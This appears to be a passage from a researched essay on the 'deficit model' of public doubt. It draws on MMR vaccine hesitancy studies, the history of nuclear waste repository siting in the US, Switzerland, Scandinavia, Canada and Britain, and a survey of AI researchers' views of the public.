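Only four of the mothers had complete confidence in MMR, and only one of those four, who had a doctorate in biology, attributed her confidence to knowing the science. The others tended to ask whether the vaccine was safe for their own child, and looked for an answer in the child's allergies, birth and family history. Most of those who worried thought three vaccines at once were too much for a small child's immune system. Many mothers avoided raising their doubts with a family doctor, partly because they knew doctors earned money for meeting vaccination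 targets.

Many parents accepted several of the department's "myths" and swapped conspiracy theories, but still had their child vaccinated. Some said they did not know enough to refuse. One mother, aged 21, thought MMR might cause autism but could not afford separate vaccines, and reasoned that she would rather have an autistic child than lose her daughter to measles. The girl's father was going to take her for the injection.

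The team then sent 1,135 mothers a questionnaire based partly on what parents had said in the interviews. *Is the cultural context of MMR rejection a key* (Cassell, Leach and colleagues, 2006) reports the answers of the 452 who replied. The table gives the share who strongly held each view.

| View | Chose MMR on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| MMR is too much in one go | 22% | 86% |
| Not enough research has been done on MMR | 33% | 84% |
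| There is no scientific proof that MMR causes autism or other problems | 64% | 16% |
| You can't trust the government over science | 34% | 71% |
| I am suspicious of the drug companies' influence | 52% | 82% |
| The most important thing is that parents have the choice | 74% | 92% |

The two groups of mothers differed most over the facts. The gap was 64 percentage points on whether MMR is too much in one go, 37 on trusting the government and 18 on parental choice, which most mothers in both groups valued. This supports the deficit model more than its critics usually allow. But the mothers answered after deciding whether to vaccinate, so some may have adopted the beliefs to justify their decision. Also, 60 percent of those who received the questionnaire did not return it.

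Few of the mothers in the right-hand column rejected vaccination itself. Of the 193, 79 had chosen separate vaccines and 48 had only delayed MMR, so about two-thirds wanted to protect their children against measles with a separate vaccine or at a later date. Most of them would have learned little from leaflets about the dangers of measles, since 80 percent of the 193 already considered it a serious disease.

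### Is distrust the better explanation?

Goldenberg argues that the real problem is distrust. On this view, health agencies answer a question about populations ("is MMR safe for children in general?") while parents ask about their own child. The agencies mistake the parents' dissatisfaction for ignorance and damage trust further by refusing to engage with it. A Canadian government leaflet told parents that severe reactions were "very rare", which does not help a parent who wants to know whether her child will have one. Parents' groups wanted more research into these reactions, and Goldenberg regards this as a demand for a say in science rather than hostility to it.

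This explains why official reassurance so often failed to persuade parents. But "safe for most children, not for mine" is still a factual claim. It implies that eczema or a family history of allergy makes MMR dangerous for a particular child, and Goldenberg concedes that such accounts do not match what immunologists know. Goldenberg adds in a later commentary that hesitant parents tend to have university degrees, which rules out a general lack of education as the cause, though educated parents can still be wrong about a vaccine.

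The evidence from Brighton on trust is mixed. In the survey, mothers who avoided MMR distrusted the government more. But about a third of the mothers who accepted MMR on time also felt strongly that they could not trust the government over science, so distrust alone did not determine whether a mother accepted the vaccine. In the interviews, Poltorak and colleagues found that trust in government mattered less than a mother's confidence in her own decision, and few mothers brought up BSE or GM food. American Scientist's *The Trust Fallacy* (2021) warns more generally that exaggerating the public's distrust of science can misdirect money and policy.

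### The 2014 trial

Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, tested what happens when someone corrects a parent's false belief, using a representative sample of American parents. In June 2011, parents answered eight questions about their attitudes to vaccines. About 12 days later, 1,759 of them returned and saw one of five items, assigned at random:

- an explanation of the evidence against a link between MMR and autism, taken almost word for word from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency
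- a description of the symptoms and dangers of the three diseases
- a mother's account of her baby's stay in hospital with measles
- photographs of children with the diseases
- a text about feeding birds, which served as the control

The correction weakened the belief it addressed, that some vaccines cause autism in healthy children. It cut the odds of a parent agreeing more strongly with that claim by 45 percent. Among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, the estimated share who strongly agreed fell from 8.9 to 5.1 percent.

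Yet those same parents became less willing to vaccinate. In the control group, 70 percent of them said they would be very likely to give MMR to a future child, compared with about 45 percent of those who read the correction. The second figure is calculated from the trial's odds ratio of 0.36, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.64. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. If the control figure is right, the share among parents who read the correction could be anywhere from about 32 to 60 percent.

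None of the other messages raised parents' intention to vaccinate either, and two of them increased parents' fears. Among the third of parents least favourable to vaccines, the photographs raised the share who strongly agreed that vaccines cause autism to 12.6 percent. The mother's story raised the share who thought serious side effects from MMR were very likely from 7.7 to 13.8 percent. Perhaps thinking about sick children made every danger to a child, real or imaginary, seem more likely.

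The correction reduced a false belief, as the deficit model predicts, but the objection remained. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that wary parents defended their attitude by thinking of other concerns. The Brighton survey suggests what those concerns might be. A mother who worries about autism, an overloaded immune system and the drug companies still has the last two worries after someone addresses the one about autism.

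The "least favourable" parents scored an average of 3.0 out of 5 on the attitude scale, the midpoint, and most of them intended to vaccinate, so they were not committed opponents. The other two-thirds were already so likely to vaccinate that no message could have raised their intention much. The trial also measured what parents said about a hypothetical child, but in practice parents may vaccinate despite their concerns, as Campbell and Bedford (2014) point out in the commentary *Vaccine promotion messages may not encourage vaccination*. The trial did not test distrust of the CDC either, because the texts did not name their source.

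### Do corrections backfire?

People often cite this trial as an example of the backfire effect, in which correcting a false belief strengthens it. Nyhan and colleagues had predicted this for the parents least favourable to vaccines, but the belief weakened, even though intention to vaccinate fell. The evidence against corrections strengthening false beliefs is much stronger than the evidence against corrections reducing the intention to vaccinate.

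The backfire effect became famous through an earlier political experiment. In 2005 Nyhan and Reifler told American conservatives that no one had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the conservatives became more convinced that such weapons had been found. *Processing political misinformation* recounts that conservatives accepted the correction when the pair tried again in 2006. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on many political issues. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that they found no backfire on any issue among liberals, moderates or conservatives.

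The backfire effect has not held up for vaccines either. Swire-Thompson (2022) lists many failures to find or repeat it, including Kathryn Haglin's *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect* (2017) and a 2020 study by Nyhan's own team. Haglin's study concerned flu vaccine, which Nyhan and Reifler had studied separately, though it is sometimes described as a failed replication of the MMR trial, as Poliscidata's *Why the 'Backfire Effect' on Flu Vaccines Might Not Hold* explains. Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, found that setting vaccine myths beside the facts made people believe the myths more. When Ecker and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, misconceptions did not rise at either of the two times they measured them. Nyhan accepted the new evidence and wrote in 2021 that corrections usually make beliefs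 at least somewhat more accurate, though the improvement often fades.

*A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* (Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues, 2017) is the closest follow-up to the MMR trial. The researchers gave 585 American parents either a correction of the autism claim or a passage about bird feeding. The correction made parents less afraid of serious side effects but no less likely to believe that MMR causes autism, the reverse of the 2014 result. Some parents also reflected on their values beforehand, on the theory that people who feel secure are more open to unwelcome facts, but this did not make wary parents more willing to vaccinate.

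A health agency therefore has little reason to fear that stating the facts will spread the myth. The finding that a successful correction can make wary parents less willing to vaccinate rests mainly on one subgroup in one trial. It is safer to conclude that correcting one belief often doesn't change a decision that depends on several beliefs.

### Information that helped

In 2015 Zachary Horne and colleagues compared a correction of the autism claim with material on the harm that measles, mumps and rubella do, including a mother's account, photographs and short warnings. Only the material on disease improved attitudes to vaccination. Very similar stories and pictures had frightened parents in Nyhan's trial, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Horne's team combined the materials and measured general attitudes, whereas Nyhan's tested them one by one and asked about specific fears. Cornelia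 Betsch and colleagues reanalysed Horne's data and argued that only undecided people had benefited, but Horne's team disputed this.

The most convincing evidence that information can work comes from the Czech Republic. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues reported in 2022 that most Czechs greatly underestimated how many doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. Many guessed that doctors were evenly split, but the great majority trusted the vaccines. The researchers told a random part of a national sample the true figure, then tracked vaccination itself rather than stated intentions. In the following months, people who had been told were more likely to get vaccinated than those who had not.

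This result supports the deficit model, though the missing fact was about doctors' views rather than how vaccines work. People who cannot judge a vaccine themselves can reasonably rely on doctors who can, provided they know what those doctors think. News reports that give equal time to a doctor on each side hide what most doctors think.

Answering parents' own concerns also helps. *What Is the State-of-the-Art in Clinical Trials on Vaccine Hesitancy 2015–2020?* describes an American trial with 762 mothers who did not intend to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. All of them watched a video recommending the vaccine, and some also watched answers to their own concerns. Answering the main concern was enough to raise intention to vaccinate among mothers of girls, while among mothers of boys intention rose when the videos answered all of their concerns.

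### Interviews, reminders and appointments

Motivational interviewing takes this further. The counsellor asks what a parent thinks, listens, asks permission before offering facts, and leaves the decision to the parent. In Quebec, Arnaud Gagneur and colleagues arranged for trained counsellors to visit mothers in maternity wards shortly after birth. The mothers became more willing to vaccinate, and more of their babies were up to date with their vaccines months later. Counsellors do give information, but only after learning what the parent doesn't know. Because a mother also gets time, attention and respect, the Quebec studies cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the facts. In a trial in American clinics, training doctors and nurses in the method also improved HPV vaccination rates.

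Other measures raise vaccination rates without trying to change opinions. Noel Brewer and colleagues reviewed the psychology of vaccination in 2017 and found little evidence that changing people's thoughts and feelings raises uptake. They found much better evidence for helping people act on intentions they already have, through reminders, prescheduled appointments and easier access. Requirements, such as those for school entry, also raise uptake.

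Reminders do not always raise vaccination rates much. *A Rapid Systematic Review of Public Responses to Health Messages Encouraging Vaccination* describes two studies of text messages about flu vaccine. In one, 81.3 percent of women who received the messages got vaccinated, against 47.1 percent of a comparison group. In the other, the vaccination rate was 52.4 percent at medical practices that sent messages and 50.7 percent at practices that did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The large gap in the first study probably also reflects other differences between the groups.

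For some families, access was the main obstacle. *MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom* cites interviews with 16 women from Gypsy, Roma and Traveller communities, who viewed MMR much as other people did. Their children missed vaccinations mainly because health services were inflexible and poor. Among Polish and Romanian families, the obstacles were language and distrust of the health system rather than of the vaccine.

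### Low uptake in 2025 and 2026

MMR uptake in England is falling again. The UK Health Security Agency's *Vaccination coverage statistics for children aged up to 5 years, England* (2026) reports that 87.9 percent of children had received a first dose by age two in the year to March 2026, down one percentage point from the year before. The figure was 91.0 percent in the 30 least deprived local authorities and 84.3 percent in the 30 most deprived. Educated parents led the decline during the scare, but uptake is now lowest in the poorest areas, which suggests that access matters more than it did then. Among five-year-olds, 92.1 percent had received a first dose, so many of the two-year-olds without one will probably get it late. These area averages cannot show why a particular child missed an appointment.

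Some parents still fear that the measles vaccine causes autism. *Why Parents Say No to Having Their Children Vaccinated against Measles*, a review of research on parents' reasons, found this fear repeatedly. It was especially strong among Somali families in Minnesota, where one parent offered as evidence "the Somali children I see who have autism". Like the parents in Wakefield's paper, this parent reported something real. The Cumbrian farmers also argued from what they saw, but they could see how sheep behaved on a fell, whereas no parent can see whether a child would have developed autism without the vaccine. Finding out whether the vaccine causes autism requires comparing many vaccinated and unvaccinated children.

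In the United States, trusting the health authorities no longer guarantees an accurate answer. In November 2025 the CDC, which had supplied the correction in Nyhan's trial, rewrote its web page on autism to say that studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. A campaign to restore trust in the agency could now lead parents towards the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Telling people what most doctors think, as the Czech researchers did, does not depend on any one agency.

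### Which remedy suited which objection

The autism claim was a disagreement about facts, and a plain correction usually weakens it. The fear that three vaccines are too much at once also concerned a question of fact, but a text about autism does not address it. In Brighton, this fear separated the two groups of mothers even more sharply than the autism claim did. Paul Offit, an American vaccine specialist, addressed it by calculating that a baby could in theory respond to about 100,000 vaccines at once. Many hesitant parents found the remark callous. They would probably have taken the same immunology better from a counsellor who first asked what worried them.

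Where parents distrusted officials or drug companies, hearing from independent doctors helped more than further statements from officials. This works only if the doctors seem independent, and some Brighton mothers thought that payments for meeting targets compromised their doctors' independence. Ending or publicising those payments would have addressed the complaint directly, but none of these studies tested either measure.

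The demand for choice was about liberty, at least for parents who thought the decision was theirs whatever the evidence showed. Free separate vaccines would have met that demand, but they would have left children unprotected between injections and might have seemed to confirm that the combined vaccine was dangerous. In the Brighton survey, 79 of the 452 mothers chose separate vaccines even though they weren't free, so offering them free might have protected many children sooner, or it might have drawn others away from MMR. The government never offered free separate vaccines, so nobody knows which effect would have been larger.

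## Nuclear waste sites: when consent mattered more than risk education

People who live near a planned nuclear waste repository can refuse it only if the law lets them, whereas parents can usually refuse a vaccine they doubt. Countries differ widely in how much say they give these residents. A repository is a network of tunnels, usually hundreds of metres underground, where engineers intend to leave radioactive waste permanently. Most specialists have long thought the risk to people above ground is very small. But experts' risk estimates do little to explain which communities agreed to host a repository and which fought it for decades.

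### How ordinary people judge a risk

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Professional risk assessors ranked them largely in order of annual deaths. Lay people, including members of the League of Women Voters, followed that order only loosely. The League members ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

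Overestimating the death toll does not explain why the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the thirty activities. Slovic's team asked lay people how many Americans each activity killed in an average year, and their answers put nuclear power lowest, at hardly anyone.

In later studies, people rated hazards on other qualities. Perceived risk rose most with what Slovic calls dread, the sense that a danger is catastrophic, involuntary, uncontrollable and unfairly shared. The dispute is partly about values. Someone who minds an imposed danger more than a chosen one has not made an arithmetical mistake. Counting expected deaths also involves a value judgement, since it treats a thousand deaths in one town as equal to a thousand scattered over a century, and leaves out who gets the electricity and who gets the waste.

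The public and engineers also disagreed about facts. When Slovic's team asked people to describe a typical reactor accident, their accounts resembled the aftermath of a nuclear war, which no engineer would accept. Early official studies had described worst cases with tens of thousands of deaths, so the public did not invent this picture on its own. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that qualities such as dread explain why people on average fear some hazards more than others, but are much worse at explaining why one person fears a given hazard more than a neighbour does. Explaining those individual differences requires looking at particular places.

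### Nevada is chosen

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for burying spent reactor fuel and set up a scientific search for two sites. By 1986 the Department of Energy had narrowed the search for the first site to Nevada, Texas and Washington state, and all three governors sued. In December 1987 Congress ended the search early and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, a dry ridge of volcanic rock about 100 miles from Las Vegas. Nevadans still call the 1987 law the "Screw Nevada bill". The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the House majority leader from Washington state, while Nevada had a small congressional delegation and no nuclear power plants.

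*Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Layman and Flynn, 1991) reports that officials and their technical experts were baffled by the opposition, and that many attributed it to irrationality and ignorance. One expert quoted in the paper said it was "embarrassingly easy to solve the technical problems". Another, Alvin Weinberg, compared fear of radiation to the old fear of witches and thought the fear of radiation might fade once environmentalists declared it unfounded.

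Slovic and colleagues surveyed more than 3,300 people in Nevada, in neighbouring states and across the country. In 1989, 69.4 percent of Nevadans said they would vote against the repository and 14.4 percent said they would vote for it. By March 1991, 80.2 percent said they would vote against it. The four surveys also asked people for the first things that came to mind when they heard of an underground repository. Of exactly 10,000 answers, 37 were the word "safe".

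Experts could in principle correct some of the answers, such as those about whether trucks carrying the waste would crash, but not others. In the national survey, 76 percent said a state that produces no high-level waste should not have to take it. 73.6 percent of Nevadans wanted the state to keep fighting even if that meant turning down federal benefits.

Distrust of DOE was more closely associated with opposition than almost anything else the team measured. The table shows how Nevadans would have voted, grouped by whether they agreed that DOE could be trusted to disclose accidents and other serious problems promptly.

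| DOE can be trusted to disclose problems | Would vote against | People |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 91.7% | 204 |
| Somewhat disagree | 85.6% | 118 |
| Neutral | 66.7% | 6 |
| Somewhat agree | 65.1% | 63 |
| Strongly agree | 33.3% | 21 |

People who already hated the project may have trusted DOE less because of it, as European consumers seem to have done with the senders of messages about GM food. But Nevadans also had evidence for their distrust. DOE ran the country's nuclear weapons plants, where decades of leaks had left a clean-up that officials expected to cost more than $150 billion, and the public had recently learned of large radiation releases from the Hanford plant in the 1940s and 1950s. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) likewise found that people's willingness to accept the site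 depended especially on their trust in DOE and on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was.

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, had urged DOE to admit what it did not know and adjust the design as it learned. Slovic and colleagues, who were pessimistic about remedies, suspected that such candour would alarm people further. Wynne's work with the Cumbrian sheep farmers suggests the opposite.

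### The advertising campaign

The nuclear industry took a different approach in 1991, when its lobby group, the American Nuclear Energy Council, paid for a campaign called the Nevada Initiative. Stauber and Rampton (1995) describe the campaign in *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste*, using leaked papers and published surveys. They criticize the public relations business, but the most damaging numbers come from the industry's own pollsters.

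A popular former sportscaster narrated the television advertisements, which began in October 1991. One showed a train ramming a waste cask at high speed to show that the cask would survive. In others, DOE scientists explained that the waste could not explode. The planners also trained scientists as a "truth response team" to answer critics, and wanted to hire local reporters to present the industry's side to their colleagues.

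Three weeks in, 72.4 percent of Nevadans had seen the advertisements. Fewer than 15 percent of those viewers said the advertisements had made them more supportive of the repository, 32 percent said less supportive, and nearly half did not believe them. The share who would vote against the repository was 73.8 percent, almost exactly what it had been before. (Slovic's team had found a higher figure in March, but in a different survey, so the gap between the two is not a sign that the campaign worked.)

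Soon afterwards a utility executive leaked the plans. The lobby group had told a state commission that it only wanted "to inform and educate the public", but the plans described a strategy for wearing down Nevada's politicians. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys began parodying the advertisements, and a restaurant boasted that its tomatoes had survived the same crash tests as the casks. In June 1992 university researchers found that, among people who had seen the advertisements, 3.3 percent trusted the repository programme more as a result and almost 41 percent trusted it less.

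Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993), in *The Nevada Initiative*, blame three things for the failure: the managers misunderstood what the dispute was about, Nevadans discovered the covert manipulation, and above all the industry lacked the trust it needed to be believed about risk. The order of events supports part of this. The November poll came before the leak, so the scandal cannot be why the advertisements failed to win votes. The June figures came after it, so the scandal may explain more of the loss of trust than the advertisements do. The claim that the campaign backfired is weaker, because it rests on people's own reports of how a message affected them, and opponents of a project tend to say that its publicity put them off. The vote question does show that a large and expensive information campaign, much of it accurate, persuaded almost nobody.

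### Yucca Mountain in 2026

Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002 and Congress overrode the veto, both of which the 1982 law allowed. The state continued to challenge the site in court and won an important case in 2004. The Environmental Protection Agency had set a radiation standard for only the first 10,000 years, although Congress had told it to follow the National Academy of Sciences, which had recommended a far longer period, up to a million years. On that point the opponents understood the science better than the agency did, or at least took it more seriously.

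DOE applied for a licence for Yucca Mountain in 2008, when Nevada's Harry Reid led the Senate. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project. The government had spent more than $15 billion on research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (2026). It had dug one five-mile exploratory tunnel, and the site held no waste.

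Yucca Mountain is still the only permanent site that federal law allows for high-level waste, as Acharya (2026) explains in *Congress welcomes Trump's nuclear waste plan*. The Trump administration asked Congress in July 2026 to change that, and Nevada's two senators introduced a bill the following week to repeal Yucca Mountain's status. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $12.04 million to guard and maintain the site and oversee the waste fund. More than 99,000 tons of spent fuel are stored at 75 places in 33 states, and the total grows by about 2,000 tons a year, according to Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026).

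### Offering money in Wolfenschiessen

If residents object to an unfair burden, an economist's natural answer is to pay them for it. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested this idea in Wolfenschiessen, a village in the Swiss canton of Nidwalden. The village was a leading candidate for a repository for low- and intermediate-level waste, which is less dangerous than spent fuel.

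In 1993 interviewers asked 305 residents whether they would accept the repository at a town meeting if federal experts had examined the site and parliament had decided to build there. The interviewers then asked again, adding that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum. Acceptance fell from 50.8 to 24.6 percent. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post on the paper, also reports a second survey of 206 residents, in which acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent. The size of the payment made no difference, even when the offer went up to $8,700 a person.

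Frey and Oberholzer-Gee call this crowding out. Many residents had been willing to take the waste as a civic duty, because the country needed a site and theirs was suitable. Once they were offered money, they judged the repository as a deal and thought it was a bad one. A rival explanation is that a large payment made the repository sound more dangerous, but when the researchers asked residents about this, few saw a connection between the money and the risk.

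The survey's offer was hypothetical, though, and everyone heard the unpaid version first. An interviewer they didn't know then in effect asked residents who had just agreed out of public spirit to name a price, so saying no was the dignified answer. A better design would have asked a separate random group about the paid version only.

Actual votes also count against the survey. *The Swiss Concept*, by Migenda and Nold, records that the canton rejected the real repository by 52 percent to 48 in June 1995, although the village itself was in favour. In 2002 Nidwalden voted again, this time only on a test tunnel, and 57.5 percent opposed it. According to NEI Magazine, voters in Wolfenschiessen, who stood to gain financially, backed the project that time too. If money drove acceptance down to a quarter, the village should have been the least likely place to vote yes.

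The crowding-out result still has value, because the payments on offer in the real votes went largely to the community, and residents who would resent a personal cheque may accept a new source of public money for their village. But the fall from 50.8 to 24.6 percent is not a reliable forecast of how people vote.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's other work gives money and risk a larger role than the famous result suggests. In *Fair siting procedures*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1996) found that willingness to accept a facility depended largely on the economic effects and risks people expected, and that a procedure they considered fair increased it. Oberholzer-Gee, Frey and colleagues (1995) put procedural fairness first in *Panik, Protest und Paralyse*, but they were asking how people wanted a site to be found. Auctions, in which the community demanding the least money gets the waste, were unpopular.

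### Three countries that let communities refuse

Finland, Sweden and Canada each have a chosen site for spent fuel, and each gave the host community a way to say no.

| | Finland | Sweden | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the search ran | Detailed studies in four municipalities during the 1990s | Letter to all municipalities in 1992 asking for volunteers | Open call in 2010, and 22 communities came forward |
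| Local right to refuse | Veto by the municipal council, in law since the 1980s | Municipal veto, which the government can override only in narrow circumstances | Right to withdraw until a final agreement |
| The host's decision | Eurajoki council, January 2000, 20 votes to 7 | Östhammar council, October 2020, 38 votes to 7 | Ignace council in July 2024, Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation in November 2024 |
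| National decision | Parliament, May 2001, 159 votes to 3 | Government, January 2022 | Site chosen November 2024, with federal assessment and licensing to follow |
| Progress | Construction licence 2015, application to operate December 2021, trial run from August 2024 | Construction began January 2025 | Planned opening in the 2040s |

The Finnish repository is many years ahead of the others. Its owner, Posiva, has dug the tunnels and practised with canisters that contain no fuel, but the regulator's review of the operating licence ran well past its original deadline at the end of 2023.

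In the 1980s Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, drilled test holes where the rock looked suitable, and protesters blocked its crews. It then asked for volunteers instead. Two small northern municipalities let SKB study them and held referendums afterwards. In Storuman 71 percent voted no in 1995, and in Malå 54 percent voted no in 1997. SKB left both places. That probably did more for its credibility than any information campaign, because the remaining candidates could see that a no vote would count. Swissinfo's *Will nuclear waste ever be as welcome in Switzerland* reports that by the 2020s most people near the chosen site supported construction.

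Within a few years, Canadian communities both rejected and approved proposed nuclear waste repositories. In January 2020, members of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation voted 1,058 to 170 against a repository beside Lake Huron for waste less radioactive than spent fuel, and the power company abandoned the project after about fifteen years of work. In 2024, residents of South Bruce, one of two finalists for a spent fuel repository, approved the project in a referendum with 51.2 percent of the vote. The repository went to the other finalist, near Ignace in north-western Ontario, where about 77 percent of participants in a community poll had supported it. Neighbouring Eagle Lake First Nation went to court, arguing that the site was also in its territory and that nobody had asked for its consent.

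### Was it consent?

The three successful countries have more in common than asking communities for consent, so being asked or not may not fully explain why Eurajoki agreed and Nevada refused.

Jobs and familiarity with the nuclear industry are a strong rival explanation for why some places accepted a waste site. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, as did Oskarshamn, the runner-up in Sweden. All four Swedish municipalities could refuse, and the two without reactors, Storuman and Malå, did. In Finland, too, support was higher in the two candidate municipalities with reactors than in the two without. People who work at a plant, or have relatives who do, know the industry at first hand and depend on it for a living. But Canada does not fit this explanation. Ignace has no reactor and said yes, while South Bruce, a short drive from one of the world's largest nuclear stations,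 was split about evenly. The Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose territory includes the station, rejected the earlier project by six to one.

Trust in the state is another possible explanation for the Finnish and Swedish results, since people in both countries trust their governments more than most people do. High general trust may be necessary, but it was not enough in Nidwalden, which voted no twice even though the Swiss also have high trust in their government.

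All the willing communities also expected to gain. Eurajoki gets property tax from the repository, and Posiva helped it pay for a new home for the elderly. Ignace signed an agreement worth about C$170 million over some eighty years, in a region that had lost mines and mills. In Sweden the nuclear companies promised the two finalists up to two billion kronor for local development, with three-quarters going to whichever town did *not* get the repository. That arrangement is hard to see as a bribe, and it suggests that people accept benefits more readily when they look like a settlement between partners than like a price. Similarly, a Swiss poll by gfs.bern, *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, found that 71 percent agreed the host region should receive compensation, so long as it was not excessive.

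A waste company that asks every town in the country and leaves when one says no will end up in a town that was fairly willing to begin with. The high support in Östhammar is therefore poor evidence that the process changed minds. An experiment that randomly gave a veto to some towns and not to other, similar ones would settle the question, but nobody ran one. Asking for consent may work mainly by finding people who don't object rather than by persuading those who do, which is enough for a government that needs somewhere to bury its waste.

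### When the neighbours said yes and the county said no

Cumbria shows how a voluntary process can fail even with nearly everything in its favour. Sellafield, in the county, holds most of Britain's high-level waste and employs thousands of people. When the British government invited communities to volunteer in 2008, only two Cumbrian districts, Copeland and Allerdale, and the county council did so. They spent more than three years studying the question. In a 2012 opinion poll, 68 percent of people in Copeland, 51 percent in Allerdale and 50 percent in the rest of the county favoured moving on to the search for a site.

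On 30 January 2013 the leaders of both districts voted to continue, but the county's leaders voted seven to three to stop. Under the government's rules both levels had to agree, so the search ended. The county's leaders doubted the local geology and feared for the Lake District's reputation. They also pointed out that the right to withdraw was only a promise, because Parliament had not put it into law. That distrust was specific, and the government could have addressed it by legislating for the right.

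Nidwalden had followed the same pattern, with a village in favour and a canton against, and Nevada roughly did too. In 2012 the commissioners of Nye County, where Yucca Mountain is, wrote to the energy secretary consenting to the repository, but the state continued to oppose it. In each case the people nearest the site were more willing to accept it than people further away, which suggests that opposition isn't just fear of radiation. The nearest communities would have had the jobs and the money, while the wider region would have shared the stigma and, in Nevada, the traffic.

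Much depends on who has to consent. Asking only the village makes volunteers easier to find but leaves everyone else with the grievance Nevada had in 1987, while giving every level of government a veto may mean that nothing is ever built. Switzerland abolished the cantonal veto in a 2003 law, leaving the final decision to a possible national referendum. In September 2022 the national waste company chose Nördlich Lägern, north of Zurich, for all the country's nuclear waste. The local mayor told an angry meeting that he had not applauded the news either. If the repository opens, it will show that a rich democracy can build one without a local veto, but construction is not due to start until 2045.

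The United States is now asking states to volunteer to host nuclear waste, with larger inducements than anyone has offered before. The Department of Energy (DOE) invited states to host "innovation campuses" that would combine waste disposal with fuel plants and perhaps reactors and data centres. It received 28 applications from 26 states and in July shortlisted Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho, according to its *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026). DOE says a campus could bring up to $50 billion in investment and nearly 25,000 jobs. *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that pairing waste disposal with new industry is wearing down decades of political resistance. Nevada did not apply, and the head of its nuclear agency gave Yucca Mountain as the main reason, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nevada has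 no interest in hosting DOE state lifecycle hub* (2026).

So far, mostly governors have volunteered. No state has signed a hosting agreement, and the towns and tribes that would live beside the waste have yet to vote on anything. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, whose governor had welcomed the plan, said he would need to learn a lot more before supporting "the rest of the country dumping its nuclear waste on Louisiana".

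## What AI researchers believe about public doubts

Most of the evidence on how experts explained opposition to GM crops, vaccines and nuclear waste comes from interviews, official documents and, in Nevada, leaked plans. For AI, there is also a survey from summer 2024, in which a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers about the technology and the public. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) lists among its main findings that researchers "tend to have a 'deficit model' of the public" and want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning only once AI systems are in use.

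### Who took part

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 43,325 papers that had appeared in four AI-related categories of the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They then emailed 99,516 of the papers' authors, chosen at random. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3 percent finished it. The final analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3 percent of those invited.

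Such a low response rate is normal for surveys of this kind (a similar one got 8 percent). But researchers who answer a survey about the public probably care more about the public than those who do not respond, so the survey may make deficit thinking look rarer than it is.

The sample was also mostly academic, with 77 percent of respondents employed by universities and research organisations and the other 23 percent by companies and government. Four-fifths were men, a quarter worked in the United States, and all had to answer in English. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so some respondents may have changed their minds since.

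### How strong is the deficit finding?

O'Donovan and colleagues report that researchers in universities, firms and the public sector were about equally likely to agree that most people do not understand the potential risks of AI, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. This finding is less precise than it sounds, because they do not report how many researchers agreed. The first statement is also close to the weakest of Meyer's three claims, a claim that even critics of the deficit model accept. It does not imply that people worry too much, since someone who misunderstands a risk may worry too little.

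Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of AI, describes a stronger result in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* She says the researchers in the UCL survey assume that people distrust AI because they have low AI literacy, which is the deficit model proper. Without the share of researchers who believe this, we can conclude only that the tendency exists. The exact figures also matter because the UCL team started out as critics of this explanation, calling it flawed in their paper's introduction before presenting any results.

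Answers to the survey's open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", better show what researchers think the public gets wrong. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorts the 3,718 answers, largely by hand. Public misunderstanding of AI was cited in 5.4 percent of them, and human extinction in 3.4 percent. The paper's example of misunderstanding is "The inability of people to recognize that current AI is not intelligent". The respondent who wrote this thinks the public is too impressed by AI. Another 3 percent of answers mentioned blind trust in AI. These researchers believe the public has a knowledge deficit, but they would expect education to make people warier of AI, whereas a company explaining its product hopes to make them less wary.

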